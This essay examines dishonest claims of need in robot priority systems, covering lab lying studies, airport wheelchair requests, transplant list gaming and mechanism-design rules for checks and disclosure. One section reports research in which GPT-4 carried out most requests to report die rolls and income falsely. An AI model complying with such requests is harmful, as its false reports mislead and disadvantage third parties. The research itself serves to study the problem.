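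In a second experiment, people did one round of tosses under identical conditions and then chose how to report another. About half chose the form and half the call. People were about four percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win they had claimed in the first round. If an airport lets people request help either at a desk or through an app, the app might therefore attract more of the false requests, even if it doesn't affect anyone's honesty.

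The rates may not transfer. The participants in the first round were 24 on average, and their lies cost a research budget a few francs rather than making an injured stranger wait. Maréchal and colleagues also mention two earlier studies that found no significant difference between reporting by telephone and by computer, although both changed the listener and the medium at the same time. Still, RobEthiChor collects conditions through an app, which is closer to the form than to the call.

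### Letting the machine make the claim

RobEthiChor also lets users lie indirectly. Bob ticks a box, and his robot later tells Alice's robot that he is ill, so he never has to tell anyone himself. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what people do when software reports for them.

Participants watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. In the first experiment, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to instruct a machine to do it, in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it is a two, report a six". Some chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from, which could be honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. The others set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

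About 95% of people who reported for themselves were honest. When people instructed a machine to report for them, about 75% of those who wrote rules were honest, as were about half of those who chose examples. Only about 15% of those who used a dial set it for complete honesty. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half of those offered a machine used it, and their honesty varied with the type of instruction in almost the same way.

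The dial may exaggerate the difference, because someone who sets it near the middle might not think of that as lying. That is less likely to explain the drop in honesty among people who wrote rules. They had to specify each false report, much as Bob does when he ticks "disabled", and a quarter of them still asked for some cheating.

Köbis and colleagues argue that people find it easier to ask for dishonesty when they don't have to say exactly what the machine should do. If so, people may be more tempted to cheat on the ethical profile than on the status, because Bob can mark down small children without stating a false fact. A button labelled "make my strongest case" would make things worse, since Bob could press it and let the app decide which conditions to add. These are inferences from a die game, and nobody has yet run the same test on the robots' own apps. Still, they suggest that an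 app should ask about each condition in plain words and never offer to fill in the answers.

The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, both for a person and for a language model. By the writers' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked the machine for more of it. Delegating to a machine may therefore be no worse than delegating to a person, as long as the user has to put the request into words.

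In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, human helpers carried out 42% of the requests for full cheating in the die game, although they could earn a bonus for complying. GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have since replaced, carried out 93%. In a second game, about reporting income for tax, human helpers carried out 26% and GPT-4 61%. Adding an explicit ban on false reports to the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance more than vaguer reminders about fairness did.

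A better-behaved model would not solve the robot's problem. In these experiments, the machine could detect that the user wanted it to cheat. Bob's robot receives only a ticked box, which looks the same whether or not he is disabled. A friend speaking for Bob might know the truth and refuse to lie for him, but RobEthiChor cannot check whether the claim is true and has no procedure for refusing.

### Robots that people can see

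A robot with a body might restore some of the restraint on lying that people lose when they fill in a form. Diana (2026) tested this in *Interactional beings* with 200 people in Europe and 75 in Japan. Participants predicted coin tosses and reported whether they had been right, and they could earn more by lying. Their partners were a person, a humanlike avatar on a screen and a physical robot that looked like a machine.

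The Europeans were more honest with the person than with the avatar or the robot, while the Japanese were about equally honest with all three. This may be a cultural difference, but the groups also differed in other ways. All the Japanese took part in a laboratory, while about half of the Europeans came from the general public. Either way, an operator in Tokyo should not assume that users there will be more honest with a person than with a robot, as participants in Zurich were.

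Diana also varied the size of the partners' pupils, because earlier research had linked large pupils to trust. The human partners wore special contact lenses for this, according to an earlier report on the project (Diana, Hortensius and Kret, 2025, *Can Robots Trust Us?*). In the final results, pupil size changed how often people lied to the avatar, in opposite directions for the two groups, but made no difference with the robot or the person. These results give designers little reason to expect that giving a robot friendlier eyes would make users honest.

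A robot's behavior seems to affect people's honesty more than its appearance does. In doctoral research, Sofia Petisca found that people cheated less beside a robot that only looked at them, but not beside one that made small talk. Cheating also fell when the robot showed that it was aware of what the participant was doing. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), a paper on how people behave when a machine might catch them lying, cites similar evidence and adds that such a robot can reduce cheating even if it cannot intervene. The paper also suggests that machines may enable dishonesty, since people can hand tasks over to them.

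But these effects depend on the robot being there at the time. When Petisca's participants did the task at home, they cheated as much with a video of a robot looking at them as they did alone. Alice and Bob enter their conditions on a phone, so any false report is already in the system before a robot looks at them. Asking people to confirm their conditions in front of the robot might help, but it would also make it easier for bystanders to overhear private information.

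Petisca also asked people about deceiving a robot. They considered it wrong but said they would feel little guilt, partly because a robot has limited abilities and no real presence. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, give a similar reason for customers' dishonesty towards AI and robots in service businesses. Neither finding quite fits a lift, because Bob's lie harms Alice and not the robot, and he might feel guilty about her if he could see her waiting.

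*Non-immersive robot teleoperation does not reliably affect egocentric dishonesty* (2026) describes an experiment in which people controlled iCub, a humanoid robot, while watching a screen. Overall, controlling the robot did not change how much they lied for their own benefit. These participants still made each choice themselves, whereas Bob's robot argues for him after he has put his phone away.

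None of these experiments with robots measured false claims about being old, injured or late. The participants lied about dice, coins and similar games. The 2025 and 2026 work shows that people sometimes lie to robots and through machines, but not how often they would invent a disability to get a lift.

### Wheelchairs at the airport

Airports already give some passengers priority based on a condition they say they have. A passenger who asks for a wheelchair may get through security faster and board early. In the United States, airlines must provide this help free to passengers with disabilities and generally may not demand a medical certificate. This is close to the system the robot researchers imagine, with a human attendant in place of the robot.

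Some airline executives believe that passengers commonly abuse wheelchair assistance. In June 2024, Barry Biffle, then chief executive of the American airline Frontier, complained of "massive, rampant abuse". He described a flight on which 20 passengers boarded with wheelchair help and only three used it on arrival.

The executive's figures of 20 and three are counts, if he remembered them correctly, but he is inferring the abuse. Some of the other 17 may have wanted to board early. Others may have had a bad hip that let them walk a short way to the exit but not stand in line at security for an hour, or may have got tired of waiting for an attendant after landing. An airline can count requests exactly, but it can't tell from them how many passengers could have managed without help, since nobody examines the passengers. An executive who pays for the attendants also has a reason to guess high.

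A large share of wheelchair requests can be false even if few passengers are dishonest. Suppose five out of 100 passengers need a wheelchair, and 5% of the other 95 ask for one anyway. That makes about five real requests and five false ones. About half of the requests are then false, although 95% of the passengers who don't need a wheelchair are honest. Biffle sees only the people who ask, so his impression and the laboratory results could both be roughly right.

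A few liars make a claim much less reliable to a robot when the condition claimed is rare. If almost nobody in a building has a serious injury, a few liars could make up half of those who say they have one. The same number falsely claiming to be elderly would hardly matter if most people in the building are.

### Doctors who put their patients first

Transplant waiting lists offer better evidence than coin games because hospitals keep records and the rules sometimes change suddenly. The stakes are also far higher. The doctor does the reporting, the patient may get an organ sooner, and the hospital gets to perform the operation.

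Until March 2002, being in intensive care could move a patient in the United States up the waiting list for a liver. A reform then based priority on laboratory results instead. In *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010), the economist Jason Snyder found that hospitals used intensive care less for patients on the list after the reform, and that the drop was sharpest in areas where several transplant centres competed.

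If doctors had been choosing intensive care purely on medical grounds, a change in the waiting-list rules should not have affected their choices. The difference between areas strengthens the case, because a general change in medical practice would have affected hospitals both with and without rivals. That comparison could still be misleading if competing hospitals happened to have different patients or more spare beds. The figures also cannot show that any particular patient did not need intensive care. A doctor who is unsure may reasonably choose intensive care because it might also get the patient a life-saving liver.

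Something similar happened in October 2018, when the American system for allocating donor hearts began to give high priority to patients on a balloon pump, a device that helps a weak heart. Doctors started using the pumps more often, and some of these patients would probably have received a different treatment under the old rules. The patients were still very ill and really were on the pump, so doctors met the rule by changing the treatment, without having to lie.

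In a German scandal that broke in 2012, doctors at several hospitals had lied by reporting that patients were receiving dialysis, which moved those patients up the liver transplant list. Investigators could establish this by comparing the reports with the hospitals' own records. The finding is firmer than in either American example, but it covers only selected hospitals, so it doesn't show how common such lying is among doctors in general.

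These doctors had professional duties, colleagues who might notice and much to lose, yet some still bent or broke the rules for a patient they knew at the expense of patients they would never meet. A daughter filling in the app for her elderly father would be in a similar position. She might never exaggerate her own needs but feel she owes it to him to exaggerate his. The die experiments would not predict what she does, because the people who lie in them mostly do so for their own gain.

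### Exaggerating and playing down symptoms

Many British doctors' surgeries ask patients to describe their problem on an online form before anyone decides how soon to see them. The patient is the only source of this information and can gain or lose by exaggerating. Someone who wants an appointment today has a reason to call a mild pain severe. But some forms stop when a patient reports a warning sign, such as chest pain, and direct the patient to emergency care. A patient who wants to see their own doctor may go back and give a milder answer.

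Neither kind of adjustment is easy to count. A form on which someone has changed "severe" to "moderate" looks the same whether they did it to influence the outcome or because they had misread the question. Researchers could compare the form with what the doctor finds later, but the pain may have eased by then. Interviews can reveal why people change their answers but not how often, and people may not admit to it.

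The robot could create the same pressure to understate. Reichert and colleagues let emergencies override the negotiation, and a shopping centre might link that override to a call for medical staff. Someone who feels faint and only wants help reaching a chair might then report being tired. The laboratory method would miss this because it is based on the assumption that nobody lies to their own disadvantage. If users' reports were added together, the understatement could also cancel out another user's exaggeration and make both users look honest.

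### What rate to expect from a robot's users

Suppose that a robot's users behave like the people who filled in the Zurich form, and that the less needy user lies successfully in a quarter of conflicts. As a rough estimate, a robot using the formula would then choose the needier user 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That is some reason to start by trusting people, at least in minor conflicts such as who waits a minute for a lift.

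The true figure could easily be lower. Falsely claiming a disability may feel worse than lying about a coin toss, and Bob might be embarrassed if Alice saw him walk easily into the lift after his robot had told hers that he had trouble standing. The figure could also be much higher. People in the coin experiments mostly reported once, while a commuter who uses the same lift every day could learn that nothing happens to people who exaggerate their needs. Once people believe that everyone else is exaggerating, they may stop thinking of it as lying.

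An operator could measure this without accusing anyone, much as the experimenters did with their coins. The app would ask every new user about the same conditions. It would tell half of them, chosen at random, that their answers affect who goes first, and tell the other half, truthfully, that their answers only help the building plan its services. If 12% of the first group and 7% of the second say they are injured, the prospect of priority has added about five percentage points. Some of those extra people will really be injured but would not have mentioned it if it made no difference. Five points would therefore be an upper estimate of the lies that priority encouraged, provided that few people in the first group hid a real injury.

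## Checks and penalties

The argument that every report must give the user the same chance of going first depends on nobody checking the reports. If somebody might check, a lie becomes riskier than the truth, because only the lie can fail the check. The robot can then let reports affect the order if it checks often enough.

### How often to check

Suppose Bob gains b from a lie that nobody checks and loses F if a check exposes it, both compared with telling the truth. If the chance of a check is q, lying brings him on average

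(1 − q) × b − q × F

He has no reason to lie when this is zero or less, which means

q ≥ b / (b + F)

If a caught liar ends up no worse off than an honest user, F is zero and the robot has to check every claim. If F is three times b, checking one claim in four is enough, and if F is nine times b, one in ten. Bob must not be able to predict which claims the robot will check.

The operator may know the penalty, F, but can't see how much a visitor would gain by going first, b. Suppose F is 3 for everyone. Checking one claim in four deters a visitor who would gain 1, but one who would gain 9, perhaps because he is about to miss a flight, will lie unless the robot checks three in four.

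Penalties also have limits. An office building can penalize a commuter by suspending his priority for a month, but the same ban at an airport would not affect a tourist who will never use it again. A tourist who lies still risks some embarrassment and the loss of whatever chance of going first he would have had by being honest, which can be worth more than it seems.

### Favouring one user to save checks

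Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, worked out how best to use costly checks when several claimants want the same good. Their examples include a dean who has one job to give to a department and a government deciding which town gets a hospital. Each claimant knows how much benefit would come from receiving the good. The person in charge doesn't, but can find out exactly, at a cost. The model involves no payments. The aim is to get the most benefit on average, after subtracting the cost of checks.

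For a lift, the building's operator would be in charge and would need its own scale of need, whereas RobEthiChor evaluates each claim using the other user's grades.

The best rule is what Ben-Porath and colleagues call a favoured-agent mechanism. With a robot, it would work like this:

1. Before anyone reports, the operator chooses one user to favour and sets a threshold.
2. Each user reports a need, and the robot subtracts the cost of checking that user.
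3. If nobody except the favoured user is above the threshold, the favoured user goes first and the robot checks nobody.
4. Otherwise, the robot checks whoever has the highest remaining figure, who may be the favoured user. That user goes first if the claim is true, and someone else does if it is false.

No user can gain by lying, whatever the others say, because a lie can't win the turn without a check. Users who are not favoured can win only by passing one. The favoured user's report matters only when somebody else is above the threshold, and then she also has to pass a check to win. The rule therefore needs no penalty beyond refusing a liar the turn. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no other rule does better on average, including rules with many rounds of questions.

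Suppose Alice and Bob each have a great need, worth 10, with probability 0.2, and otherwise an ordinary need, worth 2. Their needs are independent, and a check costs 1. Three possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Average benefit | Average cost of checks | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 3.60 | 0 | 3.60 |
| Check every winner who claims a great need | 4.88 | 0.36 | 4.52 |
| Favour Alice unless Bob proves a great need | 4.88 | 0.20 | 4.68 |

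With a coin flip, the average benefit equals the average need, 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. At least one user has a great need in 36% of conflicts, and under the other two rules such a user always gets the lift, so the average benefit is 0.36 × 10 + 0.64 × 2 = 4.88. Those two rules differ only in how often the robot checks.

The saving of 0.16 comes from the 16% of conflicts in which Alice has a great need and Bob doesn't. The robot checks her in these conflicts if it checks every winner who claims a great need, but if it favours her, it gives her the lift without asking. Checking her would achieve nothing, because she would get the lift whatever she said.

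Bob could reasonably object, because he never goes first when he has an ordinary need, while Alice goes first 80% of the time with the same need. He must also prove a great need, while she never has to prove anything.

### Keeping the saving without the favourite

When users are alike, the operator can toss a coin in each conflict to decide whom to favour. This makes the outcome no worse on average, since Ben-Porath and colleagues show that any lottery between equally good favourites is also optimal.

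The robot could also treat both users the same way and check fewer winners. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, give a condition for how many checks this takes. For any claim, the chance that it wins and is checked must be at least its chance of winning minus the chance of winning for the claim least likely to win.

In the example, a user who claims a great need wins 90% of the time. One who admits to an ordinary need wins 40% of the time, by coin toss when both needs are ordinary. The gap is 50 percentage points, so the robot has to check only five out of every nine winners who claim a great need. This lowers the average cost of checks to 0.20, the same as with a favourite.

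The deterrence condition gives the same answer. An unchecked lie raises Bob's chance by 0.5, and if he is caught lying he loses the 0.4 chance he would have had by being honest, so q must be at least 0.5 / 0.9. The tourist who will never return would also lose that 0.4 if caught.

The coin toss is more robust than random checks because it makes honesty a user's best choice whatever the others do. With random checks, whether honesty is the best choice depends on how often other users have great needs. If 60% of users had them, an honest user with an ordinary need would win less often, and the robot would have to check five of every seven winners to keep honesty the best choice.

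### Who gets favoured

Ben-Porath and colleagues describe their mechanism as essentially a way of setting defaults. The robots already have a default, usually first come, first served. An operator could treat whoever the robot is already helping as the favoured user and require anyone who interrupts to prove a great need. Most people would probably find that easier to accept than a favourite chosen for no visible reason.

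The threshold for considering Bob's claim can be lower than the average value of Alice's need, which is 3.6. If Bob, unusually, reported a need worth 4, subtracting 1 for the check would leave 3. But once Bob has made his claim, the robot can also take Alice's report into account. There is a 20% chance that she has a great need, which leaves 9 after a check, and otherwise the robot can meet Bob's need, which leaves 3. The average is 4.2, which is more than 3.6. In this example, Bob's claim is worth considering whenever it leaves more than 2.25 after the check.

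If users differ, the calculation favours those who are more likely to have a great need, whose needs vary less, or who are harder to check. A user who refuses to let the app read a boarding card becomes harder to check, and so may become the favourite. Ben-Porath and colleagues warn that claimants may make themselves harder to check in order to be favoured. An operator who chose the favourite by order of arrival would avoid this problem, but would have to make some extra checks.

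Penalties reduce the number of checks further. If every user values a turn equally and the fine for lying is worth three turns, Ben-Porath and colleagues' rule needs a quarter as many checks. The net benefit in the example then rises from 4.68 to 4.83.

### Checking after the ride

A robot may learn the truth only after it has acted. For example, it takes Bob up in the lift because he says he can hardly stand, and it can't take back the ride when he then strides off down the corridor.

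In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk study this situation. The person in charge chooses a winner, then learns the winner's true value at no cost and can destroy a fraction c of the winner's gain. For example, a robot that discovered a user's lie halfway through an errand might abandon the errand, making c about one half. The fraction can also stand for the chance that the robot discovers the lie at all.

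If the highest claim always won, people with low needs would have almost no chance of winning honestly. They would claim the maximum, since even a penalised win leaves them something. People with moderate needs would then have to do the same. Everyone would make the same claim, and the robot would have to choose at random.

To prevent this, the lowest claim must keep a reasonable chance of winning:

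chance with the lowest claim ≥ (1 − c) × chance with the highest claim

In Alice and Bob's case, giving priority to great needs would give each user a 40% chance of going first with an ordinary need and a 90% chance with a great one. If c is one half, the lower chance has to be at least half the higher one, so 40% is slightly too low. The robot can correct this by letting the user with the ordinary need go first in one of every twelve conflicts where only the other user has a great need. This lowers the average benefit from 4.88 to about 4.67. The robot knowingly passes over the needier person in those cases because otherwise it could not trust what either user said.

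When many people compete, the best rule uses a shortlist. Everyone who claims a need above a certain level goes on it, and everyone else has a fixed, smaller chance of being added. The robot picks the winner at random from the shortlist, or from all the users if the shortlist is empty. A winner who falsely claimed a need above that level receives the penalty.

Having more people to choose from soon stops raising the average benefit. Suppose 50 people want the robot, ten with great needs and 40 with ordinary ones. If c is one half, a person with a great need can have at most twice the chance of a person with an ordinary need, which is like giving the first two lottery tickets and the second one. The ten then hold 20 of the 60 tickets, so someone with a great need wins only a third of the time. The average benefit is about 4.67, the same as with two users, even though a group of 50 almost always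 includes somebody in great need.

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk find that when there are fewer people and the penalty is stronger, the robot should set a minimum and a maximum for claims and choose the person with the highest claim in that range, drawing lots to break ties. The maximum limits what a liar can gain by exaggerating, and the minimum preserves some chance for people with little need.

Yunan Li has studied how to allocate a good when checks are costly and penalties are limited. According to City University of Hong Kong's *Research Snapshots*, Li's best rule also has a lower threshold. If every claim falls below it, the good goes to a random claimant without any checks.

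### More robots than inspectors

A hospital might have three free robots and one attendant with time to check one claim. Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, study cases like this, where there are more goods to give out than checks available. Their best rule gives some of the goods to the strongest claims, checks a random selection of those claims, and distributes the rest of the goods by lottery. The lottery has to give a person with an ordinary need the same chance of getting a robot as they would have by lying.

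This works only if people can't tell how strong the other claims are. A visitor who realises that people with strong claims will get all three robots knows that none will be left for the lottery, so her only chance of getting one is to lie. On a phone app, she might not know who else is asking, but in a hospital corridor she can often see them.

### Lies that only some people can tell

Some lies are impossible for some people, although the discussion so far has assumed that anyone could make any claim and only a check could tell whether it was true. An adult can't pass as a small child, for instance. In the model in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986), what a person can report depends on the truth about that person. Economists call this partial verification.

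Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, works through an example of theirs with three types of person. It can be turned into a case about ankles:

| True condition | Can pass as |
|---|---|
| Unhurt | Unhurt or sprained |
| Sprained | Sprained or broken |
| Broken | Broken |

An unhurt person can fake a sprained ankle but not a broken one, because nobody would believe in a break without swelling. Someone with a sprain does have swelling, so they could claim a break. Someone whose broken ankle is in a cast can't pretend to be unhurt or to have only a sprain.

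The operator wants the person with a broken ankle and the person with a sprained one to go ahead of the unhurt person. If the robot gives priority for sprains, the unhurt person will claim a sprain. If it gives priority only for breaks, the person with the sprain will claim a break, which the unhurt person can't do, and both injured people will go first. This rule works because the person with the sprain misreports, and no rule based on these reports alone can produce the same result with everyone telling the truth.

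The nested range condition rules out such cases. It requires that if one person can pass as a second, and the second can pass as a third, then the first can also pass as the third. The condition fails here because an unhurt person can pass as someone with a sprain but not as someone with a break.

When the condition holds, the designer never needs anyone to lie. If people with sprains have been claiming breaks, the designer can give a claimed sprain the same priority as a claimed break, and people with sprains can then tell the truth. This gives no one else a new opportunity, because anyone who can pass as having a sprain could already pass as having a break.

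The condition holds, for instance, if people can hide illnesses but can't invent them. But Singh and Wittman suggest in *Implementation with partial verification* (2001) that it may be too restrictive, so an operator shouldn't assume it holds for a mixture of illnesses, ages and appointments.

A rule that depends on exaggeration also puts honest people at a disadvantage. Someone with a sprained ankle who refuses to call it broken has to wait, and the robot stores a false medical detail about everyone who exaggerates.

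Strausz solves this by separating what people say from what they show. When a user says "sprained", the robot asks to see the swelling that would have supported a claim of a break. An unhurt person can say "sprained" but can't show the swelling, so both injured people can now tell the truth and go first.

### When a check gets it wrong

*Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) models tests that people pass with a probability that depends on who they are. People see the test before deciding whether to try, and they can fail on purpose. This rules out some obvious tests. If the robot gives Bob the lift when he can't climb three steps, he can get it by stopping at the second. A useful test asks for something that people with the condition can do or show more easily than people without it.

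Suppose a check exposes 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. One checked liar in five now gets through, so the deterrence condition becomes

q ≥ b / (0.8 × (b + F))

If the penalty is three times b, the robot must check about 31% of claims instead of 25%. If there is no penalty, the formula gives 125%, which is impossible. Even if the robot checked everybody, liars would still have a one in five chance of getting a turn they would not otherwise have had.

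Now suppose Alice truthfully reports an injury, and going first is worth b to her too. Her claim has a 31% chance of being checked, and a check has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, so about three in 100 honest claimants are rejected. Each of them loses a turn worth b and incurs a penalty of 3b. Averaged over all honest claimants, the loss is about an eighth of b.

An operator might hope to protect honest users by checking less often and punishing more severely. With a penalty of 39b, the robot needs to check only about 3% of claims, and about three honest claimants in 1,000 fail. But each of them loses 40b, so the average loss is still an eighth of b. If the robot checks just often enough to deter lying, the average loss is always

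b × (share of true claims rejected) / (share of false claims exposed)

This formula doesn't include the size of the penalty. A bigger penalty puts the same total loss on fewer people, and only a more accurate test can reduce that total.

Giving a second check to anyone who fails the first can greatly reduce the loss to honest users. If the two checks make mistakes independently, only 1% of true claims fail both, while 64% of false ones do. With a penalty of 3b, the robot has to check 39% of claims, but the average loss to honest users drops from 12.5% of b to about 1.6%. The improvement disappears if the mistakes aren't independent, as when someone fails both checks because their condition doesn't show up on the robot's sensor.

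If the checks deter everybody from lying, everyone who fails a check is honest. The robot would reject about 31 out of 1,000 true claims under the single-check rule. An operator looking at those 31 failures could easily conclude that lying was common and make the penalty harsher.

### Could a robot do this in a corridor?

All of these rules work only if the operator keeps following them. When deterrence works, an attendant who has to check one passenger in four may find for months that everyone is telling the truth, and will be tempted to stop checking. Once regular users notice, they can gain by lying again. Software may reduce this problem, since the robot can choose whom to check at random without letting the attendant decide.

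Software is less help when the rule requires the robot to pass over someone in obvious need, as it sometimes does in the example of checking after the ride. Bystanders would object, and staff would probably step in. If staff did this regularly, people with ordinary needs would lose the chance that had given them a reason to be honest.

The operator must also know how common great needs are to make these calculations. In *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022), Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues call this kind of assumption unrealistic and look for rules that do best in the worst case. They find that a favoured-agent mechanism is still among the best, but its threshold depends heavily on what the operator knows.

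If the operator of Alice and Bob's lift knows only that needs lie between 2 and 10, the threshold under Bayrak and colleagues' rule is 2, so the robot checks many claims. If the operator also knows limits on the average need, but not whether Alice's need tends to be high when Bob's is, the threshold rises to 10. Since Bob's claim can never be worth more than 9 after a check, Alice always goes first and the robot never checks anyone. An operator with a few weeks of records could do better than this very cautious policy.

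In the simple example, a wrong estimate does little harm. Favouring Alice unless Bob proves a great need beats a coin toss as long as fewer than seven in eight users have great needs. Honesty doesn't depend on the estimate, because Bob can win only by passing a check.

Time is likely to be a bigger obstacle. RobEthiChor's robots settled a conflict in about two-thirds of a second on average, while a one-minute check would keep both users waiting. In the example, favouring one user is better than tossing a coin only if the loss from a check is less than 6.4, and checking every winner who claims a great need is better only if that loss is less than about 3.6. These limits are high because the example values a great need at 8 more than an ordinary one. If the loser would only wait a minute for the next lift, a one-minute check uses up the whole benefit. Checking during or after the ride avoids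 the delay but leaves less to take away from a user who lied.

Checks can also miss part of what matters. Ben-Porath and colleagues consider claimants who know both checkable and uncheckable facts about themselves. Claimants will say whatever helps them most about the uncheckable facts, so under the paper's assumptions the person in charge should ignore those claims and assume the average for people with the same checkable facts. The robot could check Bob's boarding time, for example, but it would have to treat his anxiety as average for passengers on that flight, however anxious he said he was.

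## What a robot may conclude from silence

RobEthiChor lets users withhold any condition, and the robot infers nothing from the omission. But an unreported condition earns no points, so the robot in effect treats silence as a "no", and an injured user who says nothing gets the same score as an uninjured one.

What a robot may conclude from silence depends on who stays silent. In *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, Bull and Watson (2002) describe an archaeologist who may have found a rare coin. If he has the coin, he can show it to a court or hide it. If he doesn't have it, he can't prove it, because no court can search every place where the coin might be. Similarly, a user who shows the robot no medical letter may not have one, or may have left it in her bag on purpose.

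### If everyone could prove how urgent their need is

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied a seller who can prove how good a product is and who may keep quiet but can't lie. Both concluded that the seller will reveal everything, good or bad.

The same argument applies to passengers waiting for a lift. Suppose that getting the lift first is worth 10 to a third of them, 6 to another third and 2 to the rest, depending on when their flights leave. Everyone has a boarding card that proves the departure time, and showing it takes no effort.

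If nobody shows a card, the robot has to treat every passenger as average, which is 6. The most urgent passengers show their cards because they do better that way. The passengers who are still silent are now worth 4 on average, so those worth 6 show their cards too. Only the least urgent are left, and the robot can safely take silence to mean 2. Showing a card would make no difference to these passengers.

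Economists call this unravelling, and it happens with any number of levels. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) retells the argument with a crate that holds up to 100 oranges. The seller of a full crate says so, and buyers infer that any silent seller has at most 99. The seller with 99 then speaks up too, and so on down to the seller with one.

If users showed proof of every condition as readily as they show a boarding card, RobEthiChor would be right to give silent users no points. Everyone with a claim worth making would already have made it, so nobody would have to order users to disclose anything.

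### Why silence seldom means a plain no

Some people have no evidence to show. The economist Ronald Dye added this possibility in 1985, and *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) gives a simple version of his argument. A professor is negotiating his salary with a dean, who wants to pay him what he is worth. Half of such professors have no evidence either way and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The remaining quarter have bad evidence, such as a rejection, and are worth 30.

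Professors with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence keep quiet, because the dean can't tell them from the ones who have none. He pays every silent professor the average for the two groups:

(0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 30) / 0.75 = 50

Unravelling stops there because no one with a rejection will disclose it to be paid 30 instead of 50. Professors who truly have nothing to show get 10 less than they are worth.

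For a condition that is simply true or false, such as having a bad knee, the calculation is shorter. Let π be the share of users who have the condition, and s the share of those who cannot or will not show it. If nobody can fake the evidence, the chance that a silent user has the condition is

πs / (πs + 1 − π)

Suppose 40 of 100 users have bad knees and a quarter of those 40 keep quiet, so that π is 0.4 and s is 0.25. Ten of the 70 silent users then have bad knees, so a user's silence should lower the robot's estimate that they have bad knees from 40% to about 14%. But if the robot took silence for a no, it would be wrong about one silent user in seven.

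A robot could instead give silent users partial credit. Alice grades health conditions 5, and ten of the 70 silent users have bad knees, so each silent user would get a seventh of 5, or about 0.7. Since grades are whole numbers, this credit could only break a tie. The ten with bad knees would also gain no advantage over the other 60, who would get the same credit.

False claims make silence a slightly stronger sign of need. If a quarter of the 60 healthy users say they have bad knees, only 45 stay silent. The chance that a silent user has a bad knee rises to 10 in 55, or about 18%.

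When a condition is rare, a robot that assumes silent users don't have it will almost always be right, but it may still fail many of the people who do. Memon and colleagues report that on average between 1.2% and 2.4% of passengers at major airports ask for special assistance. Suppose that 2% ask, and that they make up three-quarters of those who need it. Then only about seven in every 1,000 silent passengers need assistance, but a robot that assumes none of them do would fail a quarter of all the passengers who need it.

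People may also stay silent because proving a need is too much trouble. In the earlier example of passengers worth 10, 6 and 2, suppose that showing a card now takes time or trouble equal to 3. The most urgent still show theirs, because they keep 7, which is more than they would get by staying silent. The middle group would keep only 3, so they stay silent with the least urgent and get 4. A faster scanner would save time, but it wouldn't reduce any embarrassment about showing the card.

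### When people don't reason that far

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin tested unravelling in a laboratory. One player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second player or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate.

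If both players reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom expected, everyone with a 2 or more would show it, and the guesser would take silence to mean 1. In the experiment, players showed favourable numbers and hid unfavourable ones, and many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. If only players with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet, for example, the right guess is 1.5. But if guessers tend to say 2.5, a player with a 2 does better by hiding it, because players benefit from higher guesses.

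Jin and colleagues found that the players who hid their numbers had accurate beliefs, on average, about how the others would respond, and that they hid more when they expected trusting guesses. The guessers trusted too much when they did not get repeated feedback.

A robot needs feedback too. An engineer can program it with the formula for silent users, but someone has to supply the values of π and s. The robots delete personal information after each journey, but an operator could keep anonymous counts instead. Users, for their part, have to guess how a new machine will interpret their silence. Someone who expects it to be generous may keep quiet and wait longer than she intended.

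### Promising not to hold silence against anyone

To reassure users, an operator might announce that it will draw no conclusions from silence. In the dean's case, this would mean paying every silent professor 60, the right salary for someone who really has no evidence. Hart and colleagues ask whether the listener gains anything by committing to any such rule in advance.

In their example, the dean's loss from each mistake is the square of its size. If he pays silent professors 50, he is off by 10 for the half with no evidence and by 20 for the quarter with bad evidence, so his average loss is 0.5 × 100 + 0.25 × 400 = 150. If he promises them 60, he is right about the half with no evidence but off by 30 for the quarter with bad evidence, so his average loss rises to 0.25 × 900 = 225.

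A cleverer promise doesn't help either. To persuade professors to show a rejection, the dean would have to pay more for bad evidence than for none. But professors with bad evidence are worth less than those with none, so he would be paying the less valuable group more, and he could always reduce his losses by moving the two salaries closer together. The best rule he can announce in advance therefore sets exactly the salaries he would have chosen anyway after hearing the professors out.

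Hart and colleagues prove this for a broad class of cases they call evidence games. The speaker may show all, some or none of their evidence, but can't forge any. The speaker always wants the highest reward, whatever the truth, and the listener wants the reward that fits the truth. The proof also gives the whole truth a slight advantage by assuming that speakers tell it when hiding something would bring them no more, and that there is a tiny chance it comes out anyway.

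Hart and colleagues apply the result to the right to remain silent. In the United States, a judge or jury may not hold defendants' refusal to provide information against them. Under English law since 1994, suspects have been warned that leaving out something they later rely on in court may harm their defence. Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should be free to draw inferences from silence.

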